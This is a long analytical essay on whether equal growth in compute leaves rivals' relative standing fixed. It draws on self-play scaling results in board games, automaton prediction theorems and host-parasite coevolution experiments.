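The premise holds as compute grows from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Both players improve by 510 points, a large gain, but the bigger one wins as often as before. At 10¹⁶ the bigger player has reached perfect play and can't use all of its compute, so its rival starts to catch up. After another tenfold increase both play perfectly, and they split their games evenly because whoever moves first wins and each moves first half the time. At the bottom of the range neither player has enough compute to learn anything, so doubling it makes no difference.

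Equal growth can therefore change the odds even when both players train in the same way, and near the ceiling the change favours the weaker player. A defender of the Red Queen argument can answer that interesting environments are far from their ceilings, and Hex gives this answer some support. Each additional row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If that trend continued to a 13-wide board, four sizes larger than any Jones tested, perfect play would take about 2,400 times as much compute as on the 9-wide one. The range of compute over which ratings rise also gets about 3.4 times wider with each size, if the gap between random and perfect play grows by 270 points each time. Jones writes that the gap grows by 500 points, but the fitted figure is 270, and only the lower figure is consistent with the gap of about 2,000 points that Jones reports for the 9-wide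 board.

For chess and Go, a ceiling must exist in principle, because the games are finite, but nobody knows how far away it is.

The sharp corners in the table come from the formula Jones chose, a straight slope between two flat stretches. Jones also tried a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, and found that it fitted equally well. A sigmoid is never perfectly straight, so its slope, and with it the exponent, changes a little all the way up. The data are therefore consistent with either exact scale invariance or a slow drift. If there is a drift, rivals would still offset part of an agent's gain, as the weak version of the Red Queen conclusion holds, but the strong version, in which relative standing never moves, would be false.

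The best rating at each level of compute also depends on network size. In the Hex experiment, every network's rating levelled off however long it trained, and small networks levelled off early. To keep getting the best rating for its compute, a player has to enlarge its network as its compute grows. If two rivals get the same extra compute but one keeps training a network that is too small, its odds of winning fall.

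### Other games and later results

Neumann and Gros did the same with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes, six times each from different random starting points, and rated 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. Ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute until the agents approached perfect play. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, less than half of what Jones's data imply for Hex. Neumann and Gros didn't know why. The difference comes from either the games or the networks, since Jones made networks both wider and deeper, while Neumann and Gros only made them wider.

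Agents that all learn by the same method might share the same blind spots, and their ratings against each other would then be a poor measure of how good they are. To check for this, Neumann and Gros made weaker versions of a program that plays Connect Four perfectly by adding randomness to its moves, and rated the agents only through games that involved these versions. The relationship between rating and network size was almost the same. In this case at least, a rise in rating within the pool reflected a rise in absolute capability.

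*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) varied how many positions a chess program searched before each move and tested it against the same version of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The program's rating rose from 2,697 with 10,000 searches to 2,873 with 100,000, a gain of 176 points, or an exponent of about 0.44. The estimate comes from two matches of 100 games, and each rating has a margin of error of about 60 points, so the true exponent could be noticeably higher or lower.

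*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) applied Elo ratings to tasks that have no opponent by treating separately trained agents' performances as simulated two-player games. It also fitted a straight line to rating against the logarithm of compute. This is weaker evidence for the ratio form than it may seem, because the straight line was chosen on the basis that Elo is already a logarithmic scale. The agents also never affect each other, so the results provide little evidence about rivals who adapt.

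| Contest | Elo points per tenfold compute | Exponent r | Score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, training (Jones) | 510 | 1.28 | 71% |
| Highest random number | 400 | 1 | 67% |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Chess, search before each move (*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*) | 176 | 0.44 | 58% |
| Oware, training (Neumann and Gros) | 148 | 0.37 | 56% |

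Oware, the last game in the table, is an African board game in which players capture seeds. Neumann and Gros's largest networks played it worse than their smaller ones, so its exponent is the least certain of the five.

Neumann and Gros returned to the problem in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), where they counted how often each board position occurs in the agents' games. A few positions, mostly openings, occur very often, and most occur very rarely. Roughly, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. Linguists call this pattern Zipf's law when they find it in word frequencies. The agents also got the common positions right first, which suggests why improvement might track tenfold increases in compute rather than fixed amounts. Under Zipf's law, the positions ranked from 1,001 to 2,000 together occur about as often as those ranked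 from 2,001 to 4,000, so an agent has to master twice as many new positions each time to cover the same additional share of play. This is only a partial explanation, and Neumann and Gros say that a full model linking the frequency of positions to Elo ratings is still missing.

Oware and checkers differ from the other games in a way that may explain the failures. Players remove pieces until few are left, so many games converge on the same small set of endings, which are among the most common positions. Large Oware networks got better at the endings but forgot what they had learned about openings, which matter far more. Beyond a certain size, bigger networks played worse. If two rivals both grow past that point, the larger one loses its lead and may fall behind. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the original agents had not reached perfect play. The failure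 comes from the training method, and a better method might remove it.

All of this evidence comes from board games or from tasks with no opponent. In the board games, both sides have the same legal moves, the players differ in almost nothing but compute, and nobody has to decide how much compute to buy. For such contests, the ratio form is a good approximation when play is better than random but short of perfect. None of the results supports a difference form in raw compute.

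### Unequal exponents

Many contests that matter in practice are lopsided. An attacker and a defender, or a forger and a detector, do different jobs, and compute may help one of them more. To describe this, give each side its own exponent, a for the first and b for the second. The odds in favour of the first are then

A^a / B^b

If both sides' compute grows by a factor g, the odds become (gA)^a / (gB)^b, which is g^(a − b) times what they were. Equal growth therefore leaves the odds unchanged only if a equals b. If a is larger, the first side's odds improve, and they keep improving for as long as compute gets cheaper.

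In the Hex experiment, for example, a player can spend compute on training or on a longer search before each move. Jones found that ten times more training compute made up for about fifteen times less search. Search is therefore slightly less productive, and if the exponent for training is 1.28, the one for search is about 1.08. If two evenly matched players each get ten times more compute, and one spends it on training and the other on search, the odds for the one that trains become 10^0.19, or about 1.55 to 1, so it wins 61 per cent of games. If the same exponents held over a thousandfold increase, it would win 79 per cent.

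Even a small gap between the two sides' exponents, such as 0.19, compounds as compute grows, whereas uncertainty about a shared exponent, such as whether Jones's slope is 510 or 600, leaves scale invariance intact. Unequal exponents are therefore a more serious threat to the strong conclusion than anything in the shape of the Hex curves. Some gap is likely between any two sides that use compute for different purposes, and for most real contests nobody has measured it.

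Encryption is the extreme case. To read an encrypted message by brute force, an attacker tries every possible key until one works. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, and ten additional bits multiply it by 1,024. If the attacker's compute becomes about a thousand times cheaper, the defender can cancel the gain by making the key ten bits longer.

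An attacker who can test a billion billion keys per second needs about 5 trillion years to find a 128-bit key, since on average the attacker must try half of the possible keys. A thousand times more compute cuts this to about 5 billion years, but lengthening the key to 138 bits brings it back to about 5 trillion. The new key is 8 per cent longer, so if the compute needed for encryption grows in proportion to key length, the defender needs 8 per cent more compute to offset the attacker's thousandfold increase. No fixed exponent b can describe this, because the defender's strength grows exponentially with its effort while the attacker's grows only in proportion. If both sides received and used a thousand times more compute, the attacker would fall far behind.

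The example has limits. Real attackers rarely guess keys one by one. They steal them, trick people into revealing them or look for mistakes in the software, and defenders have no equivalent of adding ten bits against these methods. Some kinds of encryption also have mathematical weaknesses that allow attacks much faster than brute force. Finally, defenders can't lengthen keys they have already used, so an attacker who recorded an encrypted message years ago can attack its original key with today's compute.

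## Outguessing a rival of similar computing power

A contest success function describes how often the player with more compute wins, but not how the extra compute helps. In many contests, extra compute helps a player predict its rival. A trading program profits if it can work out what a rival will buy next, and a goalkeeper saves more penalties if he can guess which corner the kicker will choose. Game theorists have studied prediction in games so simple that they can prove how much bigger a player has to be to outguess its rival.

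### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins a point from the hider if the coins match and loses a point to the hider if they differ. A player who tosses the coin instead of choosing a side breaks even on average, whatever the other does. The value of the game, meaning the average payoff under optimal play, is therefore 0.

Computing limits start to matter when a game has many rounds and the players cannot toss a coin in each one. Game theorists often model such a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's move and which state comes next for each move the opponent might make. The machine begins in a fixed starting state, and its size is its number of states.

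A hider might have three states, showing heads in the first two and tails in the third before starting again. A matcher that knows this can win every round by using a copy of the machine, because the two machines start in the same state, move together and always show the same side. This also works against a hider that reacts to its opponent. The hider loses every round, so the copy needs only the rules that the hider follows after a loss. A matcher that knows its rival can therefore beat it without having more states.

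Usually the matcher doesn't know which machine it faces, but it can guess and check. It assumes the hider is the first machine on a list of all possible machines and plays to match that one. If it loses a round, it crosses that machine off and moves to the next, starting from the state that machine would have reached by then. The list is finite, so the matcher eventually stops losing for good.

The problem is the length of the list. A hider with n states has n possible starting states, nⁿ possible sets of rules for what to do after a win, nⁿ for what to do after a loss, and 2ⁿ ways to assign heads or tails to its states. Multiplying these gives n^(2n+1) · 2ⁿ machines, which is 128 for two states and about 10²⁴ for ten. The hider only has to pick its machine at random from more possibilities than the matcher can tell apart, which it can do without understanding the matcher.

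### How much bigger the matcher must be

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1993, proved how fast the matcher has to grow to keep its advantage. Each player picks a machine once, at random if it likes, and the two machines then play forever. The score is the long-run average. Suppose the smaller machine has n states and the larger one has Q(n). If

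ln Q(n) / n → 0

as n grows, the value of the repeated game tends to the value of the one-shot game. This holds for every zero-sum game with finitely many moves. In matching pennies, it means that the larger player's advantage disappears.

Every polynomial satisfies the condition. If the matcher has n³ states, the expression is 0.69 for n = 10, 0.02 for n = 1,000 and 0.0003 for n = 100,000.

In the proof, the hider tosses a coin n times before the game, stores the results in its n states, and plays this list over and over. To record the list on the first pass and win from then on, the matcher would have to carry n bits from one pass to the next, but a machine with Q states can carry at most log₂ Q bits. If the hider has 1,000 states and the matcher has a million, the matcher can carry at most 20 bits about a list of 1,000 coin tosses.

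Ben-Porath made this exact by looking at a single pass through the n tosses. The matcher's play during that pass depends only on its starting state and the tosses it has seen since. From any given starting state, its chance of guessing noticeably more than half of the tosses shrinks exponentially with n. The chance that it could do this from at least one of its Q states is at most Q times larger, so this chance still tends to zero if Q grows more slowly than exponentially in n.

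Ben-Porath showed that an exponentially larger matcher does win. With about e^(c·n·ln n) states, where c is a constant, it can hold the hider to the payoff the hider would get by announcing every move in advance. In matching pennies, this means the hider loses every round. The matcher does this by guessing and checking.

Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, reduced that number for matching pennies, also called odds and evens. A single machine needs 2ⁿ states, up to a polynomial factor, to win all but finitely many rounds against every n-state hider. It needs fewer states because it doesn't have to identify the whole rival. While the matcher keeps winning, its only input is the moves the hider makes after losses, and an n-state hider can produce at most n · 2^(n+1) patterns of such moves.

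The proof that the matcher can't be much smaller is a matter of counting. A hider that cycles through ten states can follow 99 patterns of heads and tails that do not repeat within the cycle, if we ignore where the cycle starts. The matcher needs a separate loop of at least ten states for each pattern, so it needs at least 990 states. Putting n = 10 and n = 20 into the proofs gives these figures:

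| States of the hider | Minimum for the matcher | Enough, by Makarov's construction | Enough, by Ben-Porath's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 900 million | 10²⁵ |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 18 trillion | 5 × 10⁶⁰ |

Giving the hider ten more states multiplies the minimum number of states the matcher needs by about a thousand, just as adding ten bits to a key multiplies the number of possible keys a codebreaker has to search by about a thousand.

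In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) found that a matcher with 2.001ⁿ states can predict a large hider almost perfectly, and that one with 1.999ⁿ states does nearly as well, so accuracy does not drop sharply just below 2ⁿ states. How well a matcher predicts with, say, 1.5ⁿ states was an open problem.

Prediction also takes time. Neyman and Spencer cite an earlier result that a large enough matcher wins almost every round if the number of rounds grows faster than n · log n, where n is the hider's number of states. Neyman had conjectured that in much shorter games even a matcher of unlimited size gains nothing. For a hider with 1,000 states, n · log₂ n is about 10,000 rounds, although the theorem gives only the rate of growth, not the exact number.

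### Equal growth and the leader's edge

Suppose the hider has 10 states and the matcher has a billion, enough for Makarov's construction. If memory becomes ten times cheaper and both machines grow tenfold, the hider has 100 states and the matcher has 10 billion, but the matcher would need roughly 10³⁰ to beat every possible hider. After two more tenfold increases, the matcher can store only 40 bits of information about the hider's list of 10,000 tosses.

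The matcher's advantage in this game has almost vanished, even though it is still a hundred million times bigger than the hider. Under the ratio form, its odds would not have changed. When both players' numbers of states grow by the same factor, the players move towards parity, which benefits the weaker one.

This counts against the Red Queen argument in two ways. Relative standing does not stay fixed, and the hider's limits stop lowering its score against the rivals it actually meets. Its average score approaches 0, which is what an ideal maximizer would get against an equally good opponent. However, the hider remains just as exploitable, because a perfect opponent still wins every round even if the hider's machine has ten billion states.

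### Private information

The economist Arthur Robson, who was interested in why human intelligence evolved, found a game in which the race continues. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson 2001) discusses the hypothesis that our ancestors became intelligent by competing with each other rather than by finding food or avoiding predators. This kind of arms race requires that extra rationality continue to give an advantage, however rational everyone already is.

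Robson's candidate is a zero-sum game that repeats forever. A long-lived player knows the state of the world, which determines the payoffs. She faces a succession of short-lived opponents who have to infer it from her past moves. All players remember only a limited number of rounds, and their play contains some noise. Robson analysed this game in 2003 in *The evolution of rationality and the Red Queen*. According to its abstract, which he reprints in *Selected Abstracts*, sufficiently greater recall brings an advantage that does not decrease as the original level of recall rises. This is weaker than claiming that the advantage grows, but it is enough for a race to continue.

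The effect requires that the informed player does best by revealing part of what she knows. Suppose, for example, that a trader knows whether a company is sound. If it is, she buys in 55 per cent of rounds and sells in the rest, and if it isn't, she does the reverse. Her opponents guess whether the company is sound from whichever move she has made more often. An opponent who remembers 11 rounds guesses correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for one who remembers 101 rounds and 99.9 per cent for one who remembers 1,001.

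If all her opponents remember 1,001 rounds, the trader has to lower the 55 per cent to 51.6 to bring them back down to 84 per cent. But an opponent who remembers 10,001 rounds would then be right 99.9 per cent of the time. A tenfold longer memory helps as much as it did before, because the trader has adapted to how much her opponents remember.

Robson points out that Ben-Porath's players can randomize only once, when they choose a machine, and not in each round. I don't think that difference alone can explain the reversal of Ben-Porath's result.

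If the hider in matching pennies tosses a coin every round, the guesser gains nothing from memory of any length, so the race for longer memory ends. Memory stays useful in Robson's game because the trader has a secret. She could become unpredictable by buying and selling at random, but then she would earn nothing from what she knows. As long as she profits from her knowledge, her trades reveal some of it, and an opponent with a longer memory can infer more.

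The two results are compatible. Robson also counts Ben-Porath's game as an arms race, since a larger automaton can win, though it may have to be much larger. How far the results' implications differ depends on how much recall counts as "sufficiently greater". If the necessary increase grew exponentially with the level already reached, cheaper memory would ease Robson's arms race too. Still, poker, bargaining and most trading involve private information, so they are closer to his game than to matching pennies.

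A player can also predict a rival by learning what the rival wants. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) compares sophisticated players, who do this, with naive ones, who treat every new situation separately. In its model, players move in turn, and new outcomes keep appearing. If two players each choose between two moves, a game has four possible endings. With 100 possible outcomes at each ending, a naive first mover faces 100⁴, or 100 million, different games. A sophisticated one needs to learn only which outcome the other player prefers in each of 4,950 pairs.

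If new outcomes arrive neither too fast nor too slowly, the sophisticated players take over the population, even if their sophistication lowers their payoff in every game. The race then stops, and the population settles into an equilibrium in which everyone moves optimally given what the later players will do. The sophisticated players' advantage came from a better method rather than a bigger memory, and it disappears once everyone has the method.

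### When computing time has a price

Automata have a fixed size, whereas a real player can decide how long to compute. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) models this by multiplying a player's payoff by (1 − δ)ᵗ if it computes for t steps. A faster computer has a smaller δ. If a prize loses half its value every second, δ is about 10⁻⁶ for a machine that performs a million steps per second and about 10⁻¹² for one that performs a trillion.

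Their main example is a game in which Alice names a whole number and Bob wins if he can find its prime factors. Standard game theory predicts that Bob always wins, because the factors exist and he can choose to announce them. If players lose payoff for the time they spend computing, the outcome depends on how hard factoring is. Alice gets the large payoff in some equilibria if factoring is hard on average, but Bob wins if a fast method exists.

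This holds as long as the two discount rates stay polynomially related. For example, Bob's computer could perform a trillion steps, or a million squared, for every million of Alice's. If that relationship continued as both computers improved, Bob's lead would still be too small to save him, as a polynomial lead is in Ben-Porath's theorem. Cheaper compute therefore shifts this contest in Alice's favour rather than preserving the players' relative standing.

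Another of their games does fit the Red Queen argument. Two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins a prize. In equilibrium, both spend so long producing digits that the delay cancels out the value of the prize. Faster computers would make the numbers longer but still leave both players with nothing.

Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, instead penalized memory, subtracting a small amount c from each player's payoff for every state of its automaton. In a game that isn't zero-sum, they found that as c falls towards zero, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than its opponent could hold it to with a fixed move. Reducing the penalty on memory therefore doesn't select one outcome. For zero-sum games, they left open whether the outcome is unique, and noted that if it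 isn't, it could depend crucially on the players' relative computing power.

### Smaller players that come out ahead

So far the bigger player has been at least as well off as the smaller one. This must be true in a zero-sum game with full information and no penalty for computing, because the bigger player can use any strategy available to the smaller one. In other games, a player can gain from being simple, which Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet called *the tyranny of the weak* in the subtitle of their 1989 paper on bounded and unbounded players.

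Suppose two firms decide each year whether to enter a market with room for only one. A firm that enters alone earns 2, a firm that stays out earns 0, and if both enter, each loses 1. One firm uses a single-state automaton that always enters. The other has unlimited compute, works out that its rival will always enter, and stays out because that is its best reply. The simple firm earns 2 every year and the other earns nothing. More compute could leave the simple firm worse off, because if it were able to reconsider, the other firm could enter for a few years and wait for it to stop entering.

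A player that learns can be exploited through its learning rule. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies guesses whichever side the hider has shown more often, and guesses heads if the counts are equal. The hider can win every round by alternating, starting with tails. The matcher first guesses heads and loses. Tails is then ahead, so it guesses tails and loses again. The counts are now equal and the cycle repeats. The hider needs only two states to beat a matcher that counts the entire history, and those counts stay about even, so they don't reveal the pattern.

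Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues studied this kind of exploitation in general in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026). They define the deception bonus as how much more a player earns from the best sequence of moves than from announcing the best fixed set of probabilities and sticking to it. In one of their games, the learner also has a safe third move, which it chooses when its counts are equal. The deceiver still wins every second round, for an average of half a point per round, while announcing the best fixed probabilities earns nothing. There may be no bonus in games where one move is always best for the learner.

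But finding the best deception can be very hard. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that even approximating the best payoff against this type of learner is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. In one of their constructions, each move shifts the learner's scores by a different prime number, and the learner makes an exploitable mistake only when all the shifts cancel. With the first ten primes, setting up this mistake takes about 10 billion rounds. A simple learner may therefore be safe from any rival that has to work out how to exploit it, even if it is exploitable in principle.

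A longer memory can even put a player at a disadvantage. Science News' *Short memory can be good strategy* (2015) describes a simulation in which players choose between two containers of rewards. Longer memories helped players find a successful strategy, but only up to a certain length. Beyond that, their choices began to fluctuate periodically, and opponents with shorter memories could recognize and exploit the pattern.

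### From automata to neural networks

How much of this carries over to trained neural networks depends on what we count as compute. The number of states measures working memory but leaves out the program. It also grows exponentially with memory, since b bits have 2ᵇ possible states. Ben-Porath's hider with 1,000 states needs only about 10 bits of working memory to keep its place in the list, but storing the list takes another 1,000 bits.

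To record that list, the matcher needs about 1,000 writable bits. As an automaton it has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, yet any cheap computer has 1,000 bits of memory. If the hider's list and the matcher's writable memory both become ten times longer, the matcher can still record the list and still wins. Measured in bits, with the program included, equal growth does not bring these two players closer to parity. The outcome depends on whether one player's program fits into the other's memory, so the premise about ratios still holds. How far the theorem counts against the Red Queen argument therefore depends heavily on whether size is measured in states or in bits.

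In a neural network, the trained weights correspond roughly to the program, and the recent inputs and intermediate results it holds while acting correspond to working memory. If a network's weights take up far more space than its rival's working memory, the rival cannot record the network in full. But training produces regularities in the network's behaviour, and the rival can learn those from far less information than a full copy would take.

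The automata also leave out most of what developers use compute for. Ben-Porath said he did not model how a player selects its strategy, and suggested picturing players of unlimited ability who must act through limited devices. For a neural network, that selection happens during training. The number of states also doesn't measure the arithmetic behind each move. The machines stay the same size throughout the game, although Neyman and Okada (2009), in *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall*, began to study players whose limits change over time.

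Finally, a real program with a good source of random numbers can break even on average at matching pennies from the first round, against a rival of any size. Predicting a program helps its rival only where the program would do worse by acting at random, as Robson's informed player would, or where the program has regularities that its developers have not noticed.

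## Progress and cycling in co-evolution and self-play

An even score between rivals can result from three different histories. Both may have improved at the same pace, as the Red Queen argument predicts, both may have stopped changing, or both may be cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new strategy beating the previous one until an old strategy works again. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* describes the same problem for parasites and their hosts. Infection rates between contemporaries hardly change if each side keeps adapting to counter the other's new adaptations.

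Biologists use the term "Red Queen" for more than one of these histories. *Antibiotic-driven escape of host in a parasite-induced Red Queen dynamics* distinguishes an escalatory mode from a fluctuating one, in which different types of host and parasite take turns being common and neither side wins. The argument about compute is that absolute capability grows, so only the escalatory mode fits it.

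### Opponents from other dates

A time-shift test matches individuals from one point in time against opponents from their past, present and future. Biologists can run one if they can freeze their organisms or revive dormant ones, and programmers only have to save old versions.

Suppose two firms each release a new game-playing program every year. The table shows how one firm's program does against the other firm's programs from different years. In the last column, both firms' programs play only rock one year, only paper the next, and only scissors the year after, then repeat the cycle.

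| Opponent's date | Both sides improve | Both stand still | Both cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years earlier | Win | Tie | Tie |
| Two years earlier | Win | Tie | Loss |
| One year earlier | Win | Tie | Win |
| Same year | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| One year later | Loss | Tie | Loss |
| Two years later | Loss | Tie | Win |
| Three years later | Loss | Tie | Tie |

Improving and cycling programs get the same results against opponents from one year earlier or later, so testing only against those opponents would make a cycle look like progress. When the gap is two years, a cycling program, unlike an improving one, loses to the older opponent and beats the newer one.

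Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, worked out the same problem for living populations. Their model has two types of host, and each type of parasite infects only one of them. The share of hosts that belong to one type rises and falls in a regular wave, and the share of matching parasites follows a little later. If the parasites come from D years after the hosts, and each sample covers only a short time, the average chance of infection is

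½ + A · A′ · cos(2π(D − L)/T)

Here T is the length of the cycle, L is the parasite's lag behind the host, and A and A′ are the heights of the two waves. With both heights at 0.3, an invented cycle of 12 years and a lag of one year, parasites from one year earlier infect about 55 per cent of the hosts, contemporary ones 58 per cent, and parasites from one year later 59 per cent. Parasites from six years earlier and six years later both infect only 42 per cent, so the rise from 55 to 59 per cent is part of a cycle, although on its own it looks like steady progress.

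*Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* treats a result as escalation only if both sides improve, with later hosts resisting better and later parasites infecting better. If only one side improves, it is pulling ahead of the other.

### Unequal stakes

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave the classic account of escalation in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). They stressed that the two sides of a race often have different amounts at stake. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal and may still raise cubs. Selection against genes for slow running is therefore stronger in rabbits than in foxes. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life–dinner principle, and it gives one reason why prey might stay ahead of their predators.

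Rarity can have a similar effect. Every cuckoo descends from cuckoos whose eggs fooled another bird, but many host birds have ancestors that never met a cuckoo. Selection therefore acts more strongly on cuckoos to deceive than on hosts to notice.

Equal access to a resource does not guarantee equal improvement. A bank and a gang of online thieves may pay the same price for compute. The gang's whole income depends on getting past the bank's defences, whereas the bank has many other uses for its computers. Even if both had the same amount of compute, they might not use the same share of it against each other.

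A race can also end. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reviews early experiments, mostly with the gut bacterium *E. coli* and phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. These races lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where one cycle means that the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then overcome it. They stopped when the bacteria evolved a defence that the phages could not overcome, so the two sides' relative standing did not stay fixed.

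### Water fleas from a pond

The mud in some ponds preserves a record of evolutionary arms races. In a pond in Heverlee, Belgium, the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa* infects the water flea *Daphnia magna* and stops it from breeding. Both species leave dormant stages that sink into the mud, where newer layers bury older ones.

For *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores of this mud and cut them into two-centimetre slices. Each slice covered about two to four years, and the oldest was up to 39 years old. The researchers hatched flea eggs from each slice and exposed the fleas to parasites from the slice below, the same slice and the slice above.

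On average, parasites from the fleas' own time infected 65 per cent of them, compared with 55 per cent for parasites from the past and 57 per cent for parasites from the future. The parasites seem to have adapted to whichever fleas were common and lost that advantage when the fleas changed. In an arms race, the future parasites should have done best, because they had had the longest to improve.

Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than future ones in 11. The overall effect was of borderline statistical significance and came mainly from the core with three parasite samples per slice. The other core, with one sample per slice, showed no significant effect of this kind. Each slice also mixed 10 to 20 generations of fleas. When Decaestecker and colleagues simulated the coevolution without this mixing, parasites from the near future were the most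 infective, because they had just adapted to the hosts.

In the model of Gandon and colleagues, contemporary parasites do best only if they lag behind their hosts by less than a quarter of a cycle. The parasites in the pond must therefore have followed the fleas closely, which suggests they had some advantage, such as stronger selection, shorter generations or more genetic variety.

The infection rate between contemporary fleas and parasites showed no net change over the decades. By that measure, neither side gained on the other, but the time-shift test showed no sign of the absolute growth expected under the Red Queen argument. Later parasites did produce more spores and reduce the fleas' fertility more, so infection became more harmful to the fleas but not more common. An even win rate between AI systems could hide a similar change if each loss becomes more damaging.

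The parasites' increased spore production may reflect how well they fitted the fleas of their own time, rather than absolute progress. Decaestecker and colleagues note that spore production did not rise in parasites they had isolated using a standard set of fleas.

### Bacteria and viruses in the laboratory

Bacteria give a much clearer example of escalation. In *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage*, Buckling and Rainey (2002) let the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolve together with a phage. In experiments of this kind, researchers regularly move a small sample into fresh broth and freeze another for later.

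According to Gandon and colleagues' summary, phages from two transfers in the past (about 14 bacterial generations) infected fewer bacteria than contemporary phages did, and phages from two transfers in the future infected more. Such a short shift could not rule out a cycle, but Buckling and Rainey also tested shifts of up to about 30 transfers. The phages' success kept rising from past to future, so both sides were accumulating improvements.

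Such improvements can be large. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, phages from day 4 had a 0.05 per cent chance of infecting bacteria, compared with 0.4 per cent for phages from day 8 and 1.5 per cent for those from day 12. This thirtyfold increase is an absolute improvement because the comparison holds the bacteria's date fixed, though even the day 12 phages nearly always failed.

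Such a race may not go on forever. Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, combined infection tests on the same bacterium and phage with genetic data from the part of the phage that attaches to its host. They found that the arms race slowed over time, while fluctuating selection continued and became more important. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes this experiment as running for sixty rounds, far longer than most.

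This is probably because bacteria that resist many kinds of phage usually grow more slowly, and resisting each further kind slows them more. At some point, a bacterium does better by dropping an old defence. A phage that can exploit the gap then becomes common, and the race turns into a cycle. Many other organisms face similar trade-offs, so Hall and colleagues suggest that arms races may generally give way to fluctuation.

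Fluctuation seems to appear sooner outside the laboratory. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* also reviews a study of phages on the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees over six months. The phages were best at infecting bacteria from their own time or the recent past.

### More food for both sides

The Red Queen argument is about a resource that becomes more plentiful for everyone. The closest biological parallel is an experiment by Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*. They let bacteria and phages evolve together in two broths, one with ten times as much food as the other. Six populations in each broth went through 12 transfers, one every two days.

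The researchers took 20 bacterial and 20 phage samples from each population on each of six dates. They tested every phage against every bacterium from the same population, for a total of 120 × 120 = 14,400 tests per population and 172,800 in all.

Phages did significantly better against bacteria from the past than against bacteria from the future, as expected in an arms race, in five of the six rich populations but only two of the six poor ones. If food made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would still arise about one time in eight, so these counts alone are weak evidence. But in three of the poor populations and none of the rich ones, both infectivity and resistance went up and down without any overall direction.

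Lopez Pascua and colleagues give two explanations, and their mathematical model supports both. Resistance reduces a bacterium's fitness less when food is plentiful. Rich broth also supports denser populations, so bacteria meet phages more often and gain more from resisting them.

This suggests that, in a contest between AI systems, a program short of compute may have to drop its defences against old attacks to make room for new defences, so that the old attacks work again, while a program with plenty of compute can keep both. If so, cheaper compute would push rivals towards escalation and away from cycling, which would support the Red Queen argument. The comparison is loose, however, because the broth feeds only the bacteria, and the phages benefit only by having more bacteria to infect.

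Large populations can fluctuate rather than escalate. In *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution*, time-shift tests of host fertility best fit fluctuation when populations were large, and small populations showed no consistent pattern. More of a resource may make both escalation and fluctuation easier to sustain, and the drawbacks of generality may then determine which one occurs.

### The Court Jester

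Some palaeontologists doubt that rivals are the main driver of evolution. Anthony Barnosky named this view the Court Jester hypothesis in *Distinguishing the Effects of the Red Queen and Court Jester* (2001), a paper about extinct mammals of the Rocky Mountains. Under this hypothesis, physical changes such as shifts in climate, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts drive evolution more than competition between species does. These changes arrive unpredictably, no matter how well a species has kept up with its rivals.

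Michael Benton suggested in *The Red Queen and the Court Jester* (2009) that the answer depends on scale. Competition may matter most within a local community over short periods, while climate and geology may matter most across continents over millions of years. The experiments above are consistent with his suggestion but cannot test it, because the longest covers only a few decades in one pond.

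The two influences also interact. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* describes an experiment that moved bacteria and phages back and forth between rich and poor broth at three speeds. Rapid switching held back the arms race by interrupting selective sweeps, in which a helpful mutation spreads through a whole population.

For AI systems, the Jester's equivalent would be a new law or a sudden change in what customers want. If such events decided most outcomes, the Red Queen argument's opening premise, that rivals are a large part of what makes the environment hard, would be false. The biological evidence doesn't show how often such events decide outcomes for software.

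### Measuring progress in software

In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller studied simulated pursuers and evaders that evolved against each other. A pursuer's score can rise simply because the evaders got worse, so Cliff and Miller proposed testing the best individuals of each generation against opponents from earlier generations. This is half of a time-shift test, since it uses only past opponents. If progress is steady, a pursuer should beat every evader its ancestors could beat.

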